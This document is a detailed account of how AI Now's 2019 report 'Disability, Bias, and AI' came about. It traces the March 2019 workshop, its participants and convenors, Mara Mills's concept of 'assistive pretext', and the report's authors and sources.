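# How AI Now's 2019 report "Disability, Bias, and AI" came about, and who wrote it

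## The report and AI Now's research program in 2018 and 2019

*Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019), by Whittaker, Alper and nine colleagues, is a 32-page report on what happens to disabled people when AI systems classify, rank and assess them. The AI Now Institute (AI Now), a research institute on the social effects of AI that was then part of New York University (NYU), published it in November 2019. The report grew out of a workshop that AI Now held that March with the NYU Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft. Whittaker and her co-authors argue that research on AI bias (systematic error or unfairness in how an AI system treats a group of people) had concentrated on race and gender and largely left out disability. They also argue that adding disabled people to the datasets AI systems learn from will not by itself fix the harm, because the systems will still measure everyone against a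 norm.

The argument about data draws on disability studies, which examines disability as a social, historical and political matter as well as a medical one. Scholars in it distinguish a medical model, which treats disability as a defect in the individual, from a social model, which treats it as the product of disabling environments and attitudes. Under the social model, a wheelchair user's trouble at a staircase comes from the staircase. Whittaker and colleagues point out that disability covers a vast range of conditions, many of them invisible, and that some come and go within a day. A fixed category in a dataset will therefore misdescribe many of the people in it, and filling the category may require more surveillance of them.

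More data can even make matters worse for unusual people. Jutta Treviranus, a scholar at OCAD University who took part in the workshop, had shown models for self-driving cars footage of a friend who propels her wheelchair backward. The models would have run the friend over. When Treviranus later tested smarter versions, they made the same mistake with greater confidence, presumably because they had learned that wheelchairs normally travel the other way. This is an anecdote, not a controlled test, but it shows how a model that gets better at typical cases can become more confident in its mistakes about exceptions.

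### AI Now and its workshops

AI Now began with a 2016 symposium on the near-term social effects of AI, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy organized under President Obama. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google led the event and then founded the institute, which opened publicly at NYU in November 2017. Crawford said in a radio interview that they were motivated by people bringing AI into health care, education and criminal justice as if it raised only technical problems. The institute is now an independent nonprofit. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the report, directs it with Amba Kak.

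At the end of AI Now's first full year, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) listed four areas of research: bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labor and automation, and safety and critical infrastructure. It also described a series of expert meetings, including a workshop on data and immigration enforcement and a roundtable in Berlin on machine learning and inequality.

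One of these meetings is a close precedent for the disability workshop. In June 2018 AI Now gathered lawyers, social scientists and technical experts at NYU's law school to discuss lawsuits over government algorithms. The meeting's partners were the law school's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Three months later the AI Now Institute published the discussion as *Litigating Algorithms* (2018). Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, described the project in MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI* as "a convening of people who have challenged government use of these systems."

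The disability report followed much the same pattern, with two outside partners, guests from several professions and a printed list of "key questions." *Litigating Algorithms*, however, lists only organizations on its title page and goes through the day session by session. The disability report lists eleven authors, who organized it by theme and added a good deal of later research.

AI Now had also dealt with disability before March 2019, in the first session of the litigation workshop, which covered disability benefits and Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Lawyers from Idaho and Arkansas described how state agencies had moved from nurses' individual assessments to formulas that set how much care a person would receive. Many states adopted another state's tool along with its historical data, and so carried over that state's history of inadequate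 funding. Vendors often treated the tools' designs as trade secrets. In Arkansas, the system misjudged the needs of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes, which was discovered only when the code was examined closely during the lawsuit.

In the 2018 Report, Whittaker and colleagues retold the Arkansas case using the example of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. Her home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 in 2016, when a state assessor arrived with the new software on her laptop. Dobbs received no explanation and had no chance to object. Hundreds of other disabled people lost hours, and Legal Aid of Arkansas eventually won a ruling that the program was erroneous and unconstitutional.

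These cases are about disabled people, but the lawyers' questions were about due process, such as whether the state had given notice, explained its decisions and allowed people to contest them. The disability report takes up other questions and does not build on the litigation work. None of its 99 notes cites *Litigating Algorithms*, and its text does not mention the Idaho and Arkansas cases. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019) updated the litigation work in September 2019 with *Litigating Algorithms 2019 U.S. Report*, and none of the three is an author of the disability report. The disability report is more closely related to AI Now's publications on bias.

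### The case against technical fixes

Those publications criticize the belief that engineers can repair biased systems by adjusting data and code. In the 2018 Report, Whittaker and colleagues reviewed the mathematical definitions of fairness that computer scientists had proposed. Under "anti-classification," a model is fair if it does not depend on protected attributes such as race. "Classification parity" requires equal performance across groups, so that a lender's model wrongly turns down creditworthy Black and white applicants at the same rate. "Calibration" requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone, so that among defendants with similar risk scores, the same proportion reoffend, whatever their race. Outside highly constrained cases, no model can satisfy both calibration and classification parity, so choosing one of them involves a judgment about what is fair.

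Whittaker and her co-authors accepted that such measures could help people examine a system, but objected that a system can pass the test and still do harm, as when police use an accurate, "debiased" crime forecast to harass communities of color. They also recommended that university AI programs give a central place to the social sciences and humanities. They mention disability once in their ten recommendations, in a list of grounds on which technology workplaces exclude people. Three of the ten authors (Whittaker, West and Elizabeth Kaziunas) later worked on the disability report.

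In April 2019 *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) extended the criticism from the software to the industry that makes it. It reported that women made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google, and that Black workers made up 2.5 percent of Google's entire workforce. West and her co-authors argued that this underrepresentation and the bias in AI products, which companies and researchers had tended to treat separately, were two versions of one problem because both harmed the same groups. They called for research on bias to go "beyond technical debiasing" and study how people use AI in context, and for assessments of whether some systems should exist at all.

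*Discriminating Systems* announces the disability report in a footnote. In it, the three authors write that race and gender are far from the only identities that matter. They mention the recent workshop and promise a report on how disability studies "expand and complicate our notions of AI bias." They already raise some of the report's questions: what counts as a normal body, who decides, and what the consequences are. By November these questions had grown into a chapter titled "AI's Version of 'Normal'." The footnote links the project to AI Now's research on bias within about a month of the workshop, though it presents disability as a supplement to a study of gender, race and power.

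The disability report cites *Discriminating Systems* when it discusses the usual technical remedy for bias, in which engineers sort people by a single variable such as skin tone, test whether the system works equally well for each group, and modify it until it does. Whittaker and colleagues write that such remedies had already been criticized because they "promote technical fixes to social problems," and *Discriminating Systems* is the only work they cite for this. They explain that the remedy also suits disability poorly, because it depends on a label that belongs to the person, while under the social model disability can only be understood in relation to a particular setting. A test that sorts people by the label alone therefore misses much of what disables them.

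Whittaker and West were citing their own work here, so the note is not evidence of outside influence. It does show that they thought the new report used a harder case to support an objection they had already made about race and gender.

The disability report also shares examples with the 2018 Report, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. The 2018 Report used the case to illustrate a gap in legal accountability, while the disability report uses it to illustrate classification. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, and the car's software switched repeatedly between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other" in the last seconds before impact. Whittaker and colleagues ask whether it would have failed in the same way with a person in a wheelchair. Any group writing on AI in those years might have used such a famous crash, so the overlap is weak evidence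 that the disability report grew out of the 2018 one. It does fairly illustrate how the authors took material AI Now already knew well and asked about disability.

### The HireVue patent application

One of the report's examples came from research by AI Now's staff. HireVue sells large employers a system that assesses recorded job interviews by speech patterns, tone of voice and facial movements. HireVue works with each client to model a successful worker, using examples of employees the client has rewarded and promoted. An applicant who is deaf or blind, or has survived a stroke, may differ from that model in facial movements and voice for reasons unrelated to the job.

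Whittaker and colleagues then discuss a document by four inventors on detecting disability in such interviews. In the inventors' design, a neural network looks for features that recur across videos of people who identify as disabled. The system then searches for those features in new candidates' videos and, where it finds them, adjusts the candidate's automated "job performance score." The inventors present the adjustment as a protection against discrimination. Whittaker and her co-authors object that the system would diagnose people without their consent and by methods that lack a scientific basis. They add that nothing guarantees an employer will use the result in the candidate's favor, especially if another use is more profitable.

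In the main text of the report, HireVue "has" this patent, but the note beneath lists it as a patent application publication. An application describes what a company wants to protect. It does not prove that a patent office granted the claim or that the company built the product. The objections to the design hold either way, but the passage does not establish that HireVue was screening applicants for disability in 2019.

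The same note thanks Genevieve Fried, a tech fellow at AI Now, because she "unearthed this patent in the course of her research." Fried is not among the report's eleven authors, but she co-authored the 2018 Report, where she and her colleagues criticized affect recognition, software said to read emotion or character from the face, and warned in particular against linking it to hiring. Both reports rely on work by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues for the scientific side of that criticism. Fried's discovery therefore fit a line of inquiry that AI Now had pursued for at least a year. It is unclear from the note what she was working on when she found the application, or when she passed it on.

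### The 2019 Report and the choice of subject

AI Now's next annual report, *AI Now 2019 Report*, came out in December 2019, a month after the disability report. In it, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) described the tenants, students, workers and others who were demanding a halt to risky AI systems, and made twelve recommendations. One was that regulators ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives. Another was that research on AI bias move beyond technical fixes and address the politics and consequences of AI, and they named disability studies among the disciplines that should be central to the field. Four of the sixteen authors, Kaziunas, West, Whittaker and Joy Rankin, had also written the disability report.

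That recommendation had become more specific over twelve months. In December 2018 AI Now asked for "the social and humanistic disciplines," and in April 2019 for "a wider range of disciplinary expertise." It first named disability studies in December 2019. The disability project is the most likely source of the addition, because the workshop's report had come out a month earlier and four people worked on both texts.

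The report fitted a program that AI Now already had, but these publications do not show who proposed disability as a subject. On its web page for the report, the AI Now Institute calls the neglect of disability in bias research "a significant omission" and names the workshop's partners, but does not say who approached whom. The NYU Center for Disability Studies repeats AI Now's opening sentences on its own page for *Disability, Bias, and AI*, so it does not provide a second account. Crawford held positions at both AI Now and Microsoft Research, so institutional ties do not settle the question either. The idea could have come from any of the three convenors.

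## The March 2019 workshop and the eight months to publication

Whittaker and colleagues describe the workshop in a short introduction, a footnote and a list of participants on the last page. According to the introduction, the AI Now Institute, the NYU Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft convened it on March 28, 2019. In the footnote, the authors thank Meredith Ringel Morris, Megan Lawrence, Kate Crawford, Gretchen Krueger and Alejandro Calcaño Bertorelli for "organizing and managing" the event.

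Microsoft therefore did more than lend its name, since three of the five organizers held posts there. Morris worked at Microsoft Research and Lawrence elsewhere in the company, and Crawford, whom the list places at AI Now, also held a post at Microsoft Research. Krueger and Calcaño Bertorelli are not on the list, and the footnote gives no employer for them. None of the five is listed under the Center for Disability Studies, although its founders, the historian of technology Mara Mills and Faye Ginsburg, both attended. The footnote establishes who ran the workshop, but not necessarily who thought of it.

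Short descriptions tend to leave out one of the three convenors. We Count, a directory of AI inclusion projects from the Inclusive Design Research Centre, mentions AI Now and the Center for Disability Studies but not Microsoft. Microsoft's *Shrinking the ‘data desert’*, from October 2020, describes a workshop "hosted" with AI Now but does not mention the Center.

That article adds a little to the report's account. It says that "activists" attended alongside scholars and that the aim was AI systems that do not treat disabled people as edge cases. It also dates Microsoft's research on the problem to "the past year and a half," which puts the workshop near the start of that research. But the article is mainly about the company's funding of new datasets. It credits the workshop and a Microsoft research paper with finding that algorithms fail disabled people when the training data leaves them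 out. Whittaker and her co-authors are less confident that adding data will help. The article is better evidence of what Microsoft took from the workshop than of what people said there.

Almost everything on record about the workshop comes from the report itself. No agenda, advance announcement or minutes appear to be public, and the Microsoft Research and NYU Center for Disability Studies pages repeat the report's introduction.

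### The thirty participants

The list gives each person's name and affiliation. Grouped by affiliation, it looks like this:

| Affiliation | Number | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | 6 | Kate Crawford, Roel Dobbe, Liz Kaziunas, Varoon Mathur, Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker |
| Rest of New York University | 6 | R. Luke DuBois, Faye Ginsburg, Amy Hurst, Mara Mills, Emily Rogers, Marcel Salas |
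| Microsoft | 4 | Mary Bellard, Wendy Chisholm, Megan Lawrence, Meredith Ringel Morris |
| IBM | 1 | Shari Trewin |
| Benetech, a nonprofit technology developer | 1 | Jim Fruchterman |
| Other universities | 12 | Meryl Alper (Northeastern), Shiri Azenkot (Cornell), Cynthia Bennett (Washington), Jeff Bigham (Carnegie Mellon), Leah Findlater (Washington), Gerard Goggin (Sydney), Sara Hendren (Olin College), Matt Huenerfauth (Rochester Institute of Technology), Walter Lasecki (Michigan), Joanna McGrenere (British Columbia), Karen Nakamura (Berkeley), Jutta Treviranus (OCAD) |

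Sixteen of the thirty came from NYU or Microsoft. This count slightly understates the technology industry's presence, because some people, including Crawford and Bigham, had two employers. Bigham is listed here under Carnegie Mellon, and under Apple on the organizers' page for another workshop that year.

Whittaker and colleagues describe the guests as disability scholars, AI developers, and researchers in computer science and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Nakamura is a scholar who writes about disability, Trewin did accessibility research at IBM, and Huenerfauth supervised work on speech recognition for captions. AI Now's litigation workshop nine months earlier had depended on lawyers who represented disabled clients, but this guest list includes no law office or disability rights organization, so any activists who attended were listed under another affiliation.

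The list also does not record who was disabled. The report ends by arguing that disabled people "must be at the center of any approach" to AI bias, and without this information a reader cannot check how far the workshop met that standard. The authors had a good reason not to label individuals, since they warn at length about the harm disclosure can cause. A general statement about the group would have carried less risk. *Considerations for AI fairness for people with disabilities* (2019), which came out of a different workshop, says in its abstract that the workshop's participants had a range of disabilities.

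Ten of the report's eleven authors are on the list. The exception is Joy Rankin of AI Now, who may have joined the project afterward or attended without being listed. Twenty participants did not become authors.

### From discussion to text

Whittaker and her co-authors write that the report "captures and expands on some of the themes" of the workshop. They attribute no remarks to named speakers. They identify only one part of the program, an opening presentation by Mills and Hendren on terms from disability studies.

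*Disability, Bias, and AI* lists seven "key questions" that it says emerged during the workshop. One is how people can challenge or opt out of automated diagnoses. Another is what campaigners for accountable AI can learn from the tactics of the disability rights movement, and a third is whether laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act suggest ways of holding AI systems to account. The authors do not say who raised each question or whether the group agreed on them. A question similar to the one about what AI systems treat as normal appears in *Discriminating Systems*, published in April, which is some evidence that it came out of the workshop. The report is the only evidence that the other six did, and its authors presumably chose the final wording.

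In the chapters that follow, the authors attribute just two points to the discussion, both on page 20.

Workshop attendees worried about how developers add disabled people to datasets. They said that clickworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks such as labeling images, construct the data, or label it as coming from "disabled" people, on "what is effectively a hunch." In note 75 the authors explain that participants described this process from "their knowledge of current industry practice." The authors name no company, dataset or speaker, so the claim is hearsay, though the group included people well placed to know.

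Only the remark about clickworkers comes from the workshop, and the authors add the rest. They compare the practice to that of developers who simulate dark skin by altering pictures of light-skinned people, an example they take from a 2018 *Wired* article. They argue that in both cases stereotypes stand in for real inclusion, and that the resulting categories could shape how people understand disability, and even themselves. The note also mentions a Trump administration proposal to search the social media posts of people on disability benefits for signs that they were not really disabled.

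Morris's *AI and Accessibility* (2019) recounts a case close to what the participants described. Researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to imagine what they would say if they were disabled, and got stock phrases such as requests for water. Morris cites the same *Wired* article and may well have contributed to the passage, but the workers in her example invent speech, while the report also discusses workers guessing who is disabled.

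The other point is a participant's account of being unable to buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. Although the story doesn't involve AI, "Disability, Bias, and AI" uses it to show that disclosing a disability can put people at a disadvantage, and cites an article on insurers and mental illness as evidence of a wider pattern. The report then discusses software said to detect Parkinson's disease from the way someone moves a mouse. The insurance applicant knew what they were disclosing, but someone using a search engine may not know that a system is drawing conclusions about their health.

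Elsewhere, the report draws on participants' publications. Treviranus had told her story about the backward-moving wheelchair in an online essay in October 2018, five months before the workshop. Fruchterman and Joan Mellea had published their criticism of HireVue that November. Treviranus or Fruchterman might have raised these subjects again in March, but the report cites the written versions, so we can't tell from its text whether they did.

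### The October workshop in Pittsburgh

In the months before the report came out, several participants organized another meeting on the same subject. It took place in Pittsburgh on October 27, 2019, in connection with ASSETS, the conference of SIGACCESS, a computing society's special interest group on accessibility. SIGACCESS's *Call for Position Papers* (2019) appeared in May, about two months after the New York workshop, and set a deadline of July 3.

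The organizers explained the need for the meeting in SIGACCESS's *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2019). They cited the variety of disabilities and noted that people often keep theirs private for fear of discrimination, so an AI system may lack the information that standard fairness tests require. Some disabilities are also so rare that a person who has one looks like an outlier in the data rather than a member of a group.

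The same ideas appear throughout the AI Now report, but some predate its workshop. Four months earlier, Trewin (2018) had argued in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that the diversity of disability sets it apart from age, gender or race. She had also written that the literature had not yet explored disability discrimination by AI. Whittaker and colleagues cite her paper when explaining that conditions can come and go within a day. Trewin brought at least part of this argument to the March workshop.

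She was also one of the Pittsburgh workshop's eight organizers, as were four other people who had been in New York: Morris, Azenkot, Bigham and Lasecki. Bennett, Findlater, Huenerfauth, Hurst and Treviranus, who had also been in New York, wrote talks or posters for it. In all, a third of the March participants had a part in the October program.

SIGACCESS's *ACM ASSETS 2019 Workshop on AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2019) describes that program in detail. No public document does the same for the New York meeting. IBM sponsored the day and Microsoft provided breakfast. Alexandra Givens, a lawyer at Georgetown University, gave the keynote on court challenges to algorithmic systems and how existing legal theories fall short for disabled people. Nine short talks and eight posters followed. In one poster, Babak Taati and colleagues reported that facial analysis models perform poorly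 on the faces of people with dementia.

The speakers disagreed about what to do. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) wanted researchers to test where systems fail and build datasets to measure those failures. In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) argued that fairness was the wrong goal if it left existing power structures alone. Morris co-wrote the first paper and Bennett the second, and both also co-wrote the AI Now report, which cites the two papers. The report is closer to Bennett's position, since it expresses doubt that better data can solve the problem.

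The New York meeting may have helped bring about the one in Pittsburgh, since so many people were involved in both. But neither the call for papers nor the program mentions the New York meeting, and neither do the papers that Morris and Bennett published that summer. Trewin's earlier paper shows that at least one organizer was already working on the subject.

### October and November 2019

The Pittsburgh papers help date the report's text. The October issue of the SIGACCESS Newsletter carried eight of them, according to its *Inside this Issue* (2019), and Whittaker and her co-authors cite four. In one of the four, Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google found that a model for moderating conversations rated text as more toxic when it mentioned disability. The report also quotes a paper Nakamura gave at the ASSETS conference that month, on how automated tests make disabled people prove they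 are human.

Other notes give later dates. The authors consulted several websites between October 13 and November 14, and took their detailed account of how Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg from a *Wired* article of November 5. The latest source is a *Slate* article about blind people's difficulties with Facebook, dated November 20, the same day the AI Now Institute gives as the report's publication date.

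The report seems to have been finished in a hurry. In the sentence that cites the *Slate* article, the authors write that Facebook was "chronically accessible for blind users," when they must have meant "inaccessible." The table of contents lists the chapter on disability studies terms on page 7, but it begins on page 3.

These dates show only when the authors finished. Much of the text could date from the spring or summer, since writers often add recent examples to an old draft and check their links just before publication. *Discriminating Systems* promised a report, so AI Now had planned one by April. It is mostly unknown how the authors divided the work over the next six months, or whether the other participants saw a draft. Treviranus and Crawford did, since the footnote thanks them for their edits.

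The convenors then added the report to their own websites. Microsoft Research listed it as a numbered technical report, in a catalogue record dated November 23 that gives AI Now as the publisher. The NYU Center for Disability Studies posted its notice on February 9, 2020. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) lists the report among research papers that the company "co-authored" in 2019. Of the eleven authors on the title page, only Morris gives Microsoft as her affiliation.

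## Mara Mills's part in the workshop and the report

Mara Mills is a historian of media and technology at NYU who studies how engineers have drawn on knowledge about deafness and other disabilities. Her faculty profile, NYU Steinhardt's *Mara Mills*, describes her as director and co-founder of the Center for Disability Studies and a founding editor of *Catalyst*, a journal of feminist research on science and technology. HKW's *Mara Mills* (2018), a biography from a Berlin arts center, lists her projects four months before the workshop, none of which is about AI bias. She was writing a book on speech and hearing research in the Bell telephone system, a history of optical character recognition (the machine reading of print) and, with Jonathan Sterne, a history of techniques for stretching recorded sound.

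Mills helped lead one of the three organizations that convened the workshop, gave the opening presentation with Sara Hendren of Olin College, and was one of the report's eleven authors. She also wrote three of the works cited in the report's notes. She is not among the five people thanked in a footnote for organizing and managing the event.

No public document shows whether Mills proposed the workshop, but she may have helped choose the guests. In *Talking it Out*, an interview with Dylan Mulvin from about 2012, she described the research that was bringing disability studies and the study of technology together, and mentioned Hendren's design work and Gerard Goggin's early writing on disability and digital media. Hendren and Goggin both came to the workshop seven years later. This is only weak evidence that Mills suggested them, since other organizers could easily have known their work.

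### The opening presentation

Hendren and Mills's talk was meant to give people from different fields a shared vocabulary. The guests needed one because "model," for example, means a theory of disability to one group of them and part of an AI system to another. Whittaker and colleagues summarize the talk in nine entries on pages 3 to 7 and add a note to distinguish the two meanings of "model."

The first entry covers the medical and social models of disability. The medical model compares bodies with a biomedical standard of "normal," which leads to attempts to fix the person. The social model leads to changes in buildings, institutions and attitudes. Whittaker and colleagues, citing the scholar Alison Kafer, then report the criticism that the two models are hard to separate in practice, and that strict followers of the social model can play down physical suffering, such as chronic pain, that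 accessible buildings don't relieve.

The notes to this entry cite Kafer and two other scholars but not Mills. The models are widely shared in disability studies, so their inclusion is weak evidence of her influence. Her essay *Technology* (2015), written for a book of keywords in the field, is closer to the report's subject. Mills explains there that under the social model, a main source of disability is lack of access to technological systems, from workplace buildings to telephone networks. Whittaker and colleagues apply the models to a newer kind of system, software that infers a diagnosis from someone's behavior. They argue that this software reproduces the medical model because it treats the person as the problem and ignores the setting.

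Three of the other entries name Mills, including one that criticizes the term "assistive technology." The historian Katherine Ott calls the term redundant because all useful technology assists someone, and the computer scientist Richard Ladner finds it paternalistic. Mills objects that it promotes a technological fix "unconcerned with education, community support, or social change." Whittaker and colleagues make a similar argument against technical remedies for AI bias, but AI Now had been making it since at least 2018, so here Mills's work supported a position the institute already held.

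Another entry is about "use and users." Developers like to say they involve users in design, but Whittaker and colleagues point out that people may use a technology reluctantly or under compulsion, and that others reject it or cannot get it. They quote Mills on how closely technology and identity can be connected. People with cochlear implants, which are surgically implanted hearing devices, have formed advocacy groups as "users." Exclusion can also create a group, as with "print disability," a category for people who for various reasons cannot read printed material. Print disability was the subject of one of Mills's book projects.

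The report returns to the question of who counts as a user when it discusses HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job interviews. Whittaker and colleagues conclude that the employer is the user. The applicant, whose prospects depend on the result, may not even know that an AI system is involved. They don't cite Mills here, and a critic of hiring software could have reached the same conclusion without her, but a reader of the glossary will already be wary of the word "user".

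### Assistive pretext

Mills's clearest contribution to the report is the term "assistive pretext," which Whittaker and colleagues credit her with coining. They describe how developers first present a technology for disabled people as the inspiration or test case for something the general public will use. Once disability has helped justify the development and funding, developers may abandon disabled people for a larger and more profitable market.

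Their example is the curb cut, the small ramp between sidewalk and street. It illustrates only the first stage, since curb cuts proved useful to people with strollers and suitcases but wheelchair users did not lose them. They concede that the pattern is "not altogether negative."

In the same entry they mention the "disability dongle," design strategist Liz Jackson's term for high-tech solutions that bypass more basic needs, such as a stair-climbing wheelchair where a ramp would do. In CASTAC's *Disability Dongle* (2022), Jackson explains that she proposed the name as a joke in 2019, in response to a cycle in which disabled people test prototypes that never reach the market. Whittaker and colleagues cite a *Vox* article of April 30, 2019 for the term, so they added at least that reference after the workshop, and the glossary is not purely a record of what Hendren and Mills presented in March.

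*Disability, Bias, and AI* cites Mills's article *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization* (2011) for the term "assistive pretext". The article contains much of the supporting history but not the phrase. The Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Mara Mills, University of Pennsylvania* (2009) announces a talk by her on the same subject, so she had been working on that history for at least ten years before the workshop.

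In the article, Mills argues that hearing aids drove the shrinking of electronics well before computers did. Wearers wanted devices they could hide because of the stigma of deafness, so manufacturers looked for ever smaller parts. In 1938 Raytheon announced a line of tiny vacuum tubes that soon won it 95 percent of hearing aid manufacturers as customers. In the decades after the Second World War, printed circuits, transistors and then integrated circuits all reached ordinary buyers first in hearing aids. Texas Instruments entered the hearing aid business partly because customers there would pay the initial price of $10 to $16 per transistor. It brought out a transistor radio soon afterward.

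The early customers paid more and also took risks. Zenith found that humidity from the wearer's body could ruin the transistors in its new hearing aids within weeks, and the *New York Times* called the wearers "human guinea pigs."

Mills objects to that description. Much of her article describes how deaf and hard of hearing people invented, made and sold electronics. After Raytheon learned to make a more stable kind of transistor in the early 1950s, the manager in charge of producing it hired only deaf workers, who wore experimental hearing aids. Jack Kilby, who designed an integrated circuit in 1958, was wearing a hearing aid by 1960. The industry also did not simply abandon its first customers, since computer chips eventually returned to hearing aids and improved them. The article is good evidence that disabled people served as a test market, but weaker evidence that companies then abandoned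 them. *Crip Making*, a later book chapter, cites Mills's 2011 research on deaf people as testing sites for electronics that others adapted for the mainstream.

The earliest known use of the phrase came a year earlier, in the abstract of Mills's article *Deaf Jam* (March 2010). There she argues that deafness served as an "assistive pretext" for engineers "who quickly turned to more profitable applications for their devices."

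Mills defined the assistive pretext more fully in the interview with Mulvin, as one of three ways engineers have profited from deaf people's knowledge and experience. In "cross-purpose collaboration," a disability group and a company work together toward different and often conflicting ends. In "technology removal," a company takes over a device or technique and shuts out the people who developed it, who may also lose historical credit for it. In an assistive pretext, disability provides "a justification for research funding, or the test market" for a technology meant for someone else.

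That is very close to the report's definition, which also mentions both funding and testing. Whittaker and colleagues use only this one of her three concepts. They complain that AI companies treat disabled people as consumers and not as creators of technology, so the other two concepts, especially technology removal, would have suited their argument too.

### AT&T and "AI for good"

Whittaker and colleagues return to assistive pretext on page 23, with an example from *Deaf Jam* about AT&T, the company that ran the Bell System. In *On Disability and Cybernetics* (2011), Mills recounts that two men whose deaf children were pupils of Alexander Graham Bell financed AT&T's predecessor in 1877.

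In the 1940s American telephone engineers built the sound spectrograph, a machine that turns speech into a visible pattern. According to *Deaf Jam*, they wanted to make telephone transmission more efficient and to support deaf people's spoken communication. They drew on phonetics and on methods for teaching deaf people to speak. Deaf subjects who learned to read the patterns gave the engineers the best available evidence of which features of a sound wave carry information. A telephone system could discard much of the rest without listeners noticing. This finding influenced information theory, which provides the mathematics for encoding sound and images efficiently in digital form, so the work with deaf people helped engineers solve a much more general and lucrative problem.

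The machine was also good publicity. News of it reached New Zealand, where the *Wanganui Chronicle* reported on a demonstration at Bell Telephone Laboratories in November 1945 under the headline "Deaf Will 'See' Voices". According to the article, the device would help a deaf student pronounce words correctly and might one day let deaf people see what a caller was saying. The demonstrators admitted that it was not ready for the market. The article is not evidence that the engineers were insincere.

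Whittaker and colleagues cover this history in one sentence of the report, writing that AT&T publicized its work with deaf people as "a PR exercise" and "was not in fact invested in serving this population." This is harsher than Mills's abstract, which describes helping deaf people as one of the spectrograph's original purposes. The criticism also fits the spectrograph better than it fits AT&T as a whole. According to Mills's article on hearing aids, AT&T's manufacturing arm sold them from the 1920s, and after the invention of the transistor, AT&T let hearing aid makers license it without paying royalties.

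The next sentences also seem to rest on Mills's research. "Disability, Bias, and AI" says that companies try out experimental technologies on disabled people first, and that disabled customers often pay higher prices and so subsidize development for everyone else. The passage has no note, but it closely matches her account of the early transistor market.

Whittaker and colleagues then apply the history to current claims about "AI for good." Their main example is automatic lip-reading, which developers present as a way to help deaf or blind people converse. The same software could be used for invasive surveillance in public places, and the authors argue that the appealing story distracts people from this risk and makes the technology seem normal. They see a similar incentive in research funding, where the National Science Foundation asks applicants to describe the impact of their work. "Helping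 disabled people" makes a good answer even if the real goal is a wider commercial market. The authors also say, without giving a source, that the foundation does not check later whether the promised impact occurred.

The comparison with AT&T gives readers reason to be suspicious of such claims, but it can't settle any particular case. Mills could trace the spectrograph from the laboratory to its later uses, but for lip-reading the report cites a single web article from 2017 and offers no evidence that the developers had dropped deaf users.

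### Her influence and the drafting

The report's notes contain further signs of Mills's influence. For a quotation from Ott on assistive technology, the report cites page 21 of a 2002 book on the history of prosthetics, the same page Mills had cited in her hearing aid article. It also cites two articles from *Catalyst*, the journal she helped found, and its reading list includes books by Elizabeth Petrick and Bess Williamson, whose doctoral research she had praised in the interview. None of this is conclusive. The note on Ott also points to Hendren's essay "All Technology is Assistive," so either speaker could have supplied the quotation, and historians of technology would know the other works.

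It is much harder to tell whether Mills wrote any of the text. Some mistakes in the references suggest that a colleague may have written up the presentation. One note gets the title of the keywords book wrong, though it is correct two notes later. The reading list omits the word "Aids" from the title of her hearing aid article. The note on "assistive pretext" cites that article instead of *Deaf Jam*, which does contain the phrase and appears elsewhere in the report. Mills would be less likely than anyone else to make these mistakes, but the report has other signs of haste, and people do get their own references wrong. Only drafts, correspondence or a statement of who did what could settle the question.

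Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the report in the disability rights platform of her presidential campaign. She must have released the platform between the report's publication in November 2019 and the end of her campaign in March 2020. An undated notice about the citation from NYU's Steinhardt school, where Mills teaches, calls the report "a paper co-authored by Professor Mara Mills." It names none of the other authors, as is natural when a university draws attention to its own professor, and it does not explain what Mills contributed. "Co-authored" is accurate, but it does not mean that she led the project.

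Mills, Whittaker and Hendren were the guests on TechCrunch's *Artificial intelligence and disability*, a podcast episode released on December 19, 2020. Its listing divides the credit for the report differently from the title page. It describes Whittaker as "author" and Hendren as "co-author," while the entry for Mills mentions another of her publications and her post at the Center for Disability Studies, but not the report. Mills's name is on the title page, so the omission is no reason to doubt that she was an author. Both the listing and the title page give Whittaker the most prominent place.

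## The other ten authors and the people credited without authorship

Meredith Whittaker comes first on the report's title page, on a line of her own. Alphabetical order would have put her last, so her placement was deliberate. The other ten authors are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate how much each contributed. The title page also gives everyone's affiliation. The last column of the table below counts the earlier or parallel works by each author that Whittaker and colleagues cite in their notes.

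| Author | Affiliation in 2019 | Works in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker | AI Now Institute | 1 |
| Meryl Alper | Northeastern University | 1 |
| Cynthia L. Bennett | University of Washington | 1 |
| Sara Hendren | Olin College | 1 |
| Elizabeth (Liz) Kaziunas | AI Now Institute | 0 |
| Mara Mills | New York University | 3 |
| Meredith Ringel Morris | Microsoft Research | 5 |
| Joy Lisi Rankin | AI Now Institute | 0 |
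| Emily Rogers | New York University | 0 |
| Marcel Salas | New York University | 0 |
| Sarah Myers West | AI Now Institute | 1 |

Four authors worked at AI Now, three elsewhere at NYU and four at other institutions. All but Rankin are on the workshop's list of participants.

The authors cite one another in the third person, as in "Scholar Meryl Alper also notes." The citations therefore show whose research a passage draws on, but not who wrote the passage.

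### Whose research the report uses

The notes cite more works by Morris than by any other author, across four chapters. "Disability, Bias, and AI" cites her column on the ethics of AI and accessibility in discussing privacy. It describes a cooperative in France that collects data from its members, who have rare illnesses, in the hope of improving their health. The authors warn that in a country that does not guarantee health care, sharing such data could lead insurers to raise premiums or refuse coverage, and people could lose their jobs.

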